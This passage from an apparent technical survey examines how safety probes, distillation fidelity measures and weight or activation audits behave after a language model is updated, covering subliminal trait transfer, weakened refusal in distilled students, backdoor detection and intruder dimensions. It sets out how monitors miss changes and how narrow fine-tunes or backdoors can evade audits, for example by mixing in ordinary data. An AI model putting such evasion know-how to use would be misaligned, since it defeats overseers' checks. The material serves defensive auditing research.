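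Restandardising means measuring each coordinate's mean and standard deviation again on the successor. Translation and per-coordinate scaling of the activations then no longer affect the probe's output, but rotation still can. With the original mix, in which half the prompts were harmful, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate to 1.01–1.71 times its target. With a realistic mix of 1% harmful prompts, the rate rose to 4.7–24 times the target.

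In the worked example, the average score over a balanced mix of prompts is 1, one standard deviation above the harmless average. If the developer recentres on harmless prompts alone, the recentring itself raises their average to 1, and about 9% of them cross the threshold.

Realignment instead maps the successor's activations back to the old coordinates before applying the probe. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits the map to the paired activations. A Procrustes map makes the probe insensitive to rotation and translation, while a ridge map (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) makes it insensitive to roughly any linear change.

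Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half the lost AUROC counted as success. But the probes for personal data returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and maps fitted on shuffled pairs failed. Duan doesn't specify how the map was fitted, so it is unclear which changes the repaired probes were insensitive to.

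Realignment is much less reliable for the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested both kinds of map on 27 updates and datasets, keeping the old threshold. The ridge map left the rate more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27, and the Procrustes map did so in 13. The cause is uncertain. One would expect a regression to shrink whatever it can't predict and so distort the tail of the scores, but Shire and Kim's prediction of how much the maps would change the spread was wrong. AUROC was acceptable after realignment in every case, but it had been acceptable before as well.

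### Describing prompts by their angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the model's coordinates altogether. They choose a few hundred anchor prompts a₁, …, aₖ and describe each new prompt x by its angle to every anchor:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) )

Here h is the activation vector, and the probe takes the k angles as its input. If the successor processes both the prompt and the anchors, rotating its activations or changing their lengths doesn't affect the angles, but translating them does. In the main version, h concatenates the activations of all layers. The angles then stay the same if each layer is rotated separately, but change if one layer's scale changes relative to the others.

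Because the number of angles doesn't depend on the model's width, the probe can even move between unrelated models. Bakker and Louizos moved probes for trivia questions between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width. Ordinary probes performed at chance after the move, while anchored probes transferred well. When detecting unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, anchored probes had an average AUROC of 94.9 on the model they were trained on and 86.4 on another. Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B reached only 57.5, but this estimate is noisy because very few of the newer models' answers were unsafe.

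The method also helped with updated versions of one model. After refusal fine-tuning, anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2 points of AUROC, while ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8. These anchored probes were not invariant to rotation, so invariance can't explain the smaller losses. Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations from the old model, so rotating the successor's activations would have changed every angle to the anchors. Processing the anchors with the updated model restores the invariance, but the results were often no better. For Qwen2.5 3B after LoRA with 512 examples, the loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

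The anchored probes' gain may instead come from using six layers at once. Each ordinary probe used one layer, and anchored probes restricted to one layer lost 6.5 to 13 points on Qwen2.5 7B, more than the ordinary probes lost. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers would be a fairer comparison.

Bakker and Louizos report AUROC and recall at a 10% false-positive rate, but not the false-positive rate when the threshold is kept fixed. In a related test, where a probe predicted a model's own judgement of its answer, transferring the probe reduced AUROC from 99.8 to 89.0 and recall from 99.5% to 76.0%. Anyone who reuses such a probe should set a new threshold.

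| Repair | What the probe then ignores | Ranking | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | any change that keeps the order of the scores | unchanged | restored |
| Restandardising | translation and per-coordinate scaling | may change | close to target if the mix of prompts matches |
| Procrustes realignment | rotation and translation | stayed acceptable | missed in 13 of 27 cases |
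| Ridge realignment | roughly any linear change | stayed acceptable | missed in 27 of 27 cases |
| Angles to anchors, processed by the successor | rotation and the length of each activation | partly preserved | not measured |
| Angles to anchors, kept from the old model | the length of each activation | better preserved than with ordinary probes | not measured |

### Checking the probe after each update

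The developer should first run the stored harmless prompts through the successor and count how many reach the old threshold. This requires no new labels. Across all tested layers of their first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim found that such a count flagged 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and did not flag 88.6% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 1.9% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

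A developer who has kept some labelled harmful prompts can use them to check whether the update has degraded the probe's ranking or detection rate. If only the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold is enough. If AUROC has fallen, the developer can realign or retrain the probe, but should then reset the threshold using the repaired probe's scores. An update designed to evade checks may pass all those that don't use labelled harmful prompts.

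These repairs suit a probe that has to keep filtering requests, but they are the wrong step if the developer wants to know whether the model has changed. A realigned probe, like a refitted training monitor, would show nothing unusual after the toy update that reversed the harmfulness direction. Checking whether a fine-tuned model still acts on the harm it represents requires separate probes and behavioural tests.

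## Judging how closely a distilled model copies its teacher

A distilled model, or student, learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, so developers usually judge it by how well it does so. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In soft-label distillation, it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, usually by minimising the KL divergence

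KL = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) and q(y) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token y. The closeness of the copy is called fidelity, which can mean the same answers, the same probabilities or the same internal representation. The logits in the table are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Sense of fidelity | Usual measure | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
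| Same answers | top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same output first | any change that leaves the same output on top, including every order-preserving change of the logits |
| Same probabilities | KL divergence, averaged over inputs | a constant added to all logits, and nearly all changes among very unlikely outputs |
| Same representation | CCA and related scores | translation and every invertible linear map |

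None of these measures can register a difference on inputs that the developer didn't test.

Suppose a teacher refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and its student refuses it 51% of the time. Top-1 agreement on this request is perfect, although the student complies in about half of its sampled replies. KL divergence does reflect the difference, with a value of 0.62.

Students often copy poorly even when a perfect copy is possible. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that the predictions of distilled image networks differed greatly from those of teachers the same size. Adding generated images to the training set raised fidelity but lowered test accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), top-1 agreement again stayed below 100%, though students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization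 vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a student copies its teacher closely.

### Equal probabilities imply a linear map

In theory, a student that matches its teacher's probabilities exactly must also share its final representation, up to an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models whose probabilities come from a dot product:

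p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

Here f(x) is the vector the model computes for the context x, g(y) is the vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Most language models have this form, with f(x) as the last activation before the readout.

The proof compares two tokens a and b. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)). If the student, with vectors f′ and g′, has the same probabilities, then

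f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b))

With M-dimensional vectors, we choose M such pairs and put the teacher's differences in the columns of a matrix L and the student's in the columns of L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every context x. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) equals f(x) multiplied by the fixed matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The requirement that such pairs exist is called the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors differ along M independent directions. Language models easily have enough tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has about 50,000.

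The theorem covers only the last representation and requires both models to have the same width there, which excludes many distilled models. If the teacher's context and token vectors both span all M dimensions, its logits vary in M independent directions. A narrower student's logits vary in fewer, so the student can't match the teacher's probabilities exactly on all inputs.

### Nearly equal probabilities do not

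In practice, a student never matches its teacher exactly, and a small KL divergence between them guarantees very little about how similar their representations are. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing pairs of models. The second model in each pair has the same token vectors as the first, but assigned to different tokens. Each context vector moves with the vector of its most likely token and keeps the same angle to it, so the top prediction stays the same while the neighbouring tokens change.

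They then lengthened all the token vectors, which concentrates the probability on the top token. They kept the context vectors fixed, and no linear map takes one model's context vectors to the other's.

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The models in the last row are practically the same by KL but unrelated by CCA. They differ mainly in the relative probabilities they assign to unlikely tokens, and KL gives those tokens almost no weight.

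The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly equal test losses, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. This shows that equally good models can differ internally. It doesn't show that models with nearly equal probabilities can, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1.

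### A thousandfold change in a rare token

Suppose the teacher gives an opening token a probability of one in a million, and the student gives it one in a billion. The token's log-probability has fallen by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the token adds 0.000001 × 6.9 = 0.0000069 to the KL sum. The other tokens gain the lost probability, which lowers the sum by about 0.000001, so the KL divergence is about 0.000006. If this token starts a rare refusal, the student is 1,000 times less likely to start that refusal, but the KL divergence is still zero to three decimal places.

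The opposite change is more worrying if the token opens a harmful reply, and KL is even less sensitive to it. If the token's probability rises from one in a billion in the teacher to one in a million in the student, KL is only about 0.000001, because the logarithm is multiplied by the teacher's tiny probability. With ten million such prompts a day, the teacher would start this reply about once every 100 days, and the student about ten times a day.

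The opening of a reply can determine the rest. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 depends on the opening sentence. A tester would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million reply at least once. Reading the probability of an opening token takes one run of the model per prompt, but a harmful reply can open in many ways.

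Averaging over inputs can hide even a large change in a common output. If the probability of refusing harmful requests falls from 99% to 1%, KL at the position where the refusal starts is 4.5. But if one in 100,000 positions in the test text is like this, the change adds just 0.000045 to the average. The developer can avoid this by computing KL separately for harmful prompts.

Some training methods use only the teacher's k most likely tokens and so ignore rare ones. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds one artificial token that carries the total probability of all the others. This keeps the student's total close to the teacher's, but the loss doesn't depend on how the student divides that total among the individual tokens. A harmful token could become a thousand times more likely at the expense of other rare tokens without raising the loss.

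### What closeness in logits guarantees

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose comparing the logits directly. Let u(x) and u′(x) be the two models' lists of logits for context x, each shifted to average zero. The logit distance d is defined by

d² = average over contexts of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

It counts a change of 6.9 in a logit equally whether the token is common or rare. If the example's change occurred in every context, d would be about 6.9. The paper proves that

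mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where m is the width of the representation and μ is the variance of the teacher's logits along the weakest of their m directions. This variance must be above zero. If it is tiny, as seems likely in large language models, d must be tiny too for the bound to be useful.

Another theorem covers concepts that a linear probe can read from the teacher. The best new probe on the student can be worse by at most an amount proportional to d². This limit is loose for concepts that the token vectors hardly reflect, and harmfulness could be one of them.

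A small KL guarantees a small logit distance only if both models give every token a probability of at least some floor τ. The squared distance d² is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times KL. With a floor of one in a billion, this factor is about 1.7 trillion, so in the rare-token example the bound guarantees only that d² is below roughly ten million, although its actual value is about 48.

The team also trained students with each kind of loss. The SUB dataset contains generated bird pictures in 33 classes, with 33 labelled attributes such as crest colour. The teacher learned both the classes and the attributes, while the students learned only from its class outputs. The logit students in the table minimised the sum of absolute logit differences, and students trained with squared differences did about as well.

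| Dataset and model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUB, teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| SUB, KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| SUB, logit student | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, teacher | 0.54 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, KL student | 0.48 | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, logit student | 0.49 | – | 0.77 |

On SUB, the KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but it had lost nearly all the attribute information: its attribute score was close to the 0.03 expected from guessing. A developer who checked only the class labels would have missed this loss.

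Part of the difference may come from how easily each loss can be optimised rather than from the weakness of KL as a measure, because on SUB the logit students also ended up with a lower KL than the students trained to minimise it. The team didn't test language models.

In a language model, the logit distance may also be too sensitive to harmless noise. If such noise changes each of 128,000 logits by 0.1, d is 35.8. Adding the change of 6.9 in one dangerous token's logit raises d only to 36.4. Neither measure changes much, KL because the token is rare and the logit distance because it includes so many other tokens. For a safety check, the developer has to examine the relevant tokens separately.

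### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also copy traits that aren't mentioned in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and call it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a teacher prompted to love cats continues sequences of numbers and a student is fine-tuned on those numbers. The student then often names cats as its favourite animal.

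The effect is strongest when both models come from the same base. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same data named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared initialisation is required, because only a nearly identical network would map the same statistical quirks back to the same preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it is not required. They varied what teacher and student shared and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

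| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out students that didn't exceed the controls, so typical transfer between different models was even weaker. The strongest transfer often came after long training that also damaged the student's language modelling.

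With soft labels, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher transmitted more than one made from the student's own base. The team had screened the training text for bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. When the experiment used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss removed most of the effect. Using a different base model therefore doesn't reliably prevent transmission when a student learns from probabilities.

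### What a linear map hides in a student

The identifiability theorem allows a student's vectors to differ from its teacher's by a linear map, but CCA ignores more differences than that. If a matrix A maps the student's context vectors to the teacher's, equal outputs also require the student's token vectors to be Aᵀg(y), where g(y) is the teacher's vector for token y, up to a shared constant. CCA doesn't check this because it can use a different map for each set of vectors. Nielsen and colleagues show that a student can therefore score perfectly on both context and token vectors while its probabilities differ from the teacher's.

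The toy update that shrank the harmfulness coordinate failed in this way. CCA was 1, but the refusal weights hadn't changed to match, so the model complied. To check a real student, a developer can fit A to the context vectors and test whether A also predicts the token vectors.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a trait passes from teacher to student mainly as a single vector added to the activations. They measured how much the cat prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average, and in what direction, and did the same for the shift that fine-tuning caused in the student. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, but for students trained on neutral numbers their cosine similarity stayed near 0.1. Undoing the student's shift along its vector removed over half of the trait behaviour.

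Adding one vector to every activation is a translation, which CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance all ignore. If the trait were exactly one constant vector added at a layer, these scores would be the same at that layer with or without it. Real shifts vary between prompts and are altered by later layers, so the scores may change a little.

They also average over many dimensions, but the trait needs only a few of them. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students trained to match only 500 random coordinates of the teacher's hidden state acquired nearly the full preference. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, completely losing one canonical direction lowers the mean correlation by less than 0.0003.

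If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, the developer should compare average activations in raw coordinates. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) similarly works with weights, identifying the traits a student acquired by comparing its LoRA update with word directions in the base model. If the student has a different base, directions don't carry over, so behavioural tests matter more.

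Those tests can also miss traits that the student has acquired. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, which a test for the teacher's trait alone would miss.

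Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model without LoRA or Adam, using a much higher learning rate, so a developer can't assume that full fine-tuning prevents it.

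### Does refusal survive distillation?

A student can also inherit a teacher's weakened refusal from harmless training data. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened refusal in two teacher models by subtracting a multiple of each model's refusal direction from its activations. They trained students on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, then tested the students on 100 harmful ones. The transfer ratio is the increase in the student's unsafe answers divided by the increase in the teacher's.

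| Model and steering strength | Unsafe answers, teacher | Unsafe answers, student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Students of the unmodified teachers gave unsafe answers 2% of the time for Llama and 6% for Qwen. In this experiment, a student that copies its modified teacher more closely is more dangerous, so agreement with a teacher is reassuring only if the developer has checked the teacher. The team didn't steer along random directions as a control, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to refusal.

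Distilling from a well-behaved teacher doesn't ensure that the student will keep refusing harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small chat models from larger ones on ordinary instructions, formatting the training data either as plain text or with special chat markers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the benchmark where each chat-trained student deteriorated most.

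| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled on chats | Fine-tuned on chats, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did as much damage as distillation, so imitating the teacher was probably not the cause. The paper attributes the damage mainly to the student's chat format. But the rate for Gemma rose sharply only when both the student and the teacher used that format. It was 18.3% when only the student used it and 16.9% when only the teacher did.

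*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a broader comparison of 32 models, also concludes that distillation and other post-training may systematically degrade safety. The size of the loss depends on the method. *aiXamine* (2026) found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 reduced resistance to adversarial prompts to near zero, while another method, IDA, reduced it only moderately.

The same paper describes the R1 students' representations as nearly orthogonal to those of their base models, but Tsatsos measured high cosines for R1 students built on some of the same base models. Differences in layers, prompts or centring could explain the conflict. Neither result shows whether a student refuses.

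A more direct test is to measure the student's log-odds of refusing versus complying at the start of its reply, and compare them on each prompt with those of the teacher and of the student before distillation. The prompts should be harmful and should cover both the formats used in training and those users will use. For students that reason before they answer, the developer also needs to sample full replies, because whether the student refuses may not be settled until later in the reply.

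## Auditing a fine-tuned model from its weights and activations

An auditor who has the weights of a fine-tuned model and of its parent can start by subtracting one from the other:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

Subtracting the parent's weights from the successor's to get ΔW needs no prompts, so it also covers changes that appear only on inputs nobody thought to try. But it assumes that the two models use the same coordinates. Suppose a layer of the parent copies its two inputs unchanged, so its matrix is the identity. In the successor, the same layer rotates its inputs by 90 degrees and the next layer rotates them back. The model's outputs stay the same, but the first layer's ΔW has the rows (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Its Frobenius norm is 2, which is 1.41 times the original layer's norm of √2. Two unrelated large matrices of equal norm give about the same ratio, so the auditor would conclude that the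 developer had replaced the layer.

Subtraction therefore suits a short fine-tune, but the auditor first has to undo any rotation made for quantisation.

Even with shared coordinates, the size of ΔW doesn't reliably predict how behaviour changes. In the toy model, two changes to the refusal weights (2, 3) each give ΔW a norm of 2 but have opposite effects on the harmful request's score. Changing the weights to (2, 1) lowers the score from 5 to 3, below the threshold of 4, so the model complies. Changing them to (2, 5) raises the score to 7, so the model still refuses.

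### The two factors of a LoRA update

With LoRA, the new matrix is

W_new = W_old + (α/r) BA

where B and A are the two thin matrices, r is the number of columns in B, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A leaves the update unchanged, because BGG⁻¹A = BA. If G multiplies everything by 10, B becomes ten times as large and A shrinks to a tenth, while the model stays the same. The norms of A and B are therefore arbitrary. Training normally starts with B at zero and A random, so an adapter that has learned nothing already has a sizeable A.

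Rankings of the adapter's r components are arbitrary too. Suppose BA is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and the adapter stores each diagonal entry as one component. Removing the second component changes the update by 1. Now let G have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first component becomes the matrix with rows (3, −3) and (0, 0), and the second becomes the one with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). They still add up to the same update, but removing the second now changes it by √10, or about 3.16. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that the choice of G can make this change arbitrarily large but never smaller than the smallest non-zero singular value of BA, which is 1 here.

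The paper tested this on six trained adapters, three for sentiment and three for recognising paraphrases. It ranked each adapter's components by gradient size before and after rescaling them in a way that changed no predictions. Of the 12 top-ranked components, a median of five stayed in the top 12 for the sentiment adapters and four for the paraphrase adapters, so the ranking was largely arbitrary. This mattered little in these adapters when the rankings were used for pruning. Deleting the lowest-ranked quarter of components under each ranking removed quite different sets, but the resulting accuracies differed by a median of only 0.34 percentage points for sentiment and 0 for paraphrases.

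The effect was much larger for attention heads, which can be rescaled in the same way. In the worst case, two copies of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but their gradient rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to delete. After the deletions, one copy was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%. The paper's strongest rescalings used factors from 0.125 to 10, whereas balancing the paired weights of eight public models took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. Ordinary models should therefore show smaller effects, but rescaling by factors between 0.5 and 2 still produced an accuracy gap of 17.89 points in one test.

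Giving the two factors equal norms removes the effect of rescaling but not of mixing components, as in the worked example. The auditor can avoid both problems by computing (α/r)BA and examining only that product.

### Reading the singular vectors of a weight change

The singular value decomposition splits the weight change ΔW into a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. Audits differ in how they use these vectors.

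| What the auditor examines | What it ignores | What can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular values of ΔW | which inputs and outputs the change affects | a rotation of the successor alone |
| Left vectors uᵢ of ΔW | which inputs trigger the change | a rotation of the successor alone |
| Right vectors vᵢ of ΔW | what the change writes | a rotation of the successor alone |
| Left vectors of W_new compared with those of W_old | singular values and right vectors | a rotation, or old singular values that are nearly equal |

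*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the left vectors to find backdoors and signs of unlearning. It measures the model's activations along the main directions of change in the matrices through which attention and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. In its example, one such direction cleanly separated prompts with a backdoor's trigger from prompts without it.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* converts the same kind of vectors into tokens, so the auditor can read what the update makes the model write. The method keeps the top four vectors of each matrix. The direction in the *Watch the Weights* example ranked twelfth in its matrix, so a cutoff of four would have excluded it. The method also decodes uᵢ and −uᵢ, because reversing uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves their term the same. From uᵢ alone, an auditor can learn that an update concerns refusal, but not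 whether the update adds or removes refusal.

Ranking the terms by σᵢ treats the layer's inputs as equally large in every direction. If ΔW is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, the first term looks ten times as important as the second. But if the inputs have a typical size of 1 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second, the terms change the output by about 1 and 10. The auditor can correct for this by computing the singular values of ΔW C^½ instead, where C is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. These values also stay the same if both models undergo the same compensated change of input coordinates. However, the uncorrected ranking is safer for finding backdoors, because a backdoor's trigger may use a direction in which ordinary text hardly varies, and the correction would push the term for that direction to the bottom of the list.

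### New singular vectors after LoRA

The last row of the table describes a test from *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024). They decompose the old and new matrices separately and compare each of the new matrix's top ten singular vectors with all the old ones. They call a new vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every old vector is below a threshold ε.

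In LLaMA-2 7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. A LoRA update of rank 2,048 on maths also had none. Reducing the intruders' singular values after training restored much of the model's lost ability to predict its original kind of text and barely reduced its performance on the new task.

However, the count depends more on the training method than on what the model learned, which is a problem for a safety audit. Full fine-tuning on harmful data could easily produce no intruders. The test can also miss a complete change in what a layer does. Suppose the old weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the new one has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). Their left singular vectors are the same, so there are no intruders. But the old matrix maps the input (0, 1) to (0, 1), and the new one maps it to (2,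 0).

An intruder can also be a mix of old singular vectors rather than a new direction. An equal mix of four old singular vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder at ε = 0.6. Small changes can produce such mixes when old singular values are close together. If a 2×2 diagonal matrix has entries 1.001 and 1, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular vectors by 44 degrees. The top ten singular values are usually further apart, so the test is more reliable for their vectors than for lower-ranked ones. If the developer has rotated the residual stream, nearly every left singular vector of the matrices that write to it will count as an intruder.

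### Average activation differences on unrelated text

Weights show what an update could do, but not which parts of it matter on actual text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran narrowly fine-tuned models and their parents on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between each pair's middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

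They interpreted these averages mainly by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model name a related word, and by adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. When they added the average to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer was about coffee and cats.

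The team then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested the agent on 33 models fine-tuned on false beliefs, harmful advice, secret words or the cat preference. A second language model graded each of the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
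| Activation differences and up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For the models trained on harmful advice, the agent only had to name the topic or notice that the advice was bad. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is far too large for lenient grading to explain, and the agent with activation differences asked a tenth as many questions.

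The method finds average differences, which are translations, and CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance always miss these because they are invariant to translation. But the method misses changes that average out. If a backdoor shifts activations only when its trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one of the 10,000 samples, the average contains only a ten-thousandth of the shift.

The method is also mostly insensitive to the size of the difference. The team searched for the strongest steering that still produced coherent text, and tuned the strength separately for the word-naming prompt. A tiny difference can therefore give as clear a result as a large one, so the result shows the subject of the fine-tuning but not how strongly the fine-tuning affects the model.

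The team itself raises the main objection: they suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning sample concerned the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the parent model's component. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would predict. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing other directions in that model did similar damage.

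Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten on the subject weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B the mixture also weakened the false belief that the team was trying to plant, but the other two models lost much less of it. A developer could therefore easily hide a narrow fine-tune this way, and one who mixes data for ordinary reasons would hide it by accident. Broad chat training also left little or no trace, although it changes behaviour far more than training on a false fact about baking. A readable trace is good evidence of a narrow fine-tune, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

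### Low drift and lost refusals in guard models

Other audits measure how far activations moved on harmful prompts, and their results can directly contradict each other. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models (classifiers that screen requests for other systems) on 2,000 harmless instructions. They also trained a regularised version of each, with a penalty on movement along safety-related directions.

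Safety drift is the average distance that activations moved within a 32-dimensional safety subspace. Class distance is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation, and the Fisher score is that distance divided by the spread within the two classes. All three were measured at the last layer examined.

| Model | Refusals | Safety drift | CKA with original | Fisher score | Class distance |
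|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 12.19 |
| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0% | 48.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, regularised | 75% | 30.44 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 11.36 |
| LlamaGuard, original | 5% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 12.34 |
| LlamaGuard, fine-tuned | 15% | 45.99 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 9.97 |
| LlamaGuard, regularised | 25% | 38.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 11.25 |
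| WildGuard, original | 35% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 11.03 |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 5% | 17.21 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 7.94 |
| WildGuard, regularised | 20% | 17.17 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 8.64 |

WildGuard drifted least of the three fine-tuned models, but its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. The regularised Granite Guardian drifted almost twice as far, yet it still refused 75% of the prompts and had a CKA of 0.98. An auditor who relied on drift would have wrongly judged WildGuard the safer model. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of activations, as measured by CKA and the Fisher score, predicts safety more reliably than drift does.

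Their own table doesn't support this well. The case against drift relies on comparing raw distances across models, whose activations can differ greatly in scale. In all three models, the fine-tuned version that drifted less also refused more, though WildGuard's two drifts are nearly equal. CKA can't separate the two LlamaGuard versions, and a CKA of 0.83 accompanied a rise in refusals in LlamaGuard but a fall in WildGuard. CKA with the original model measures how much fine-tuning changed a model, and that change can be for better or worse.

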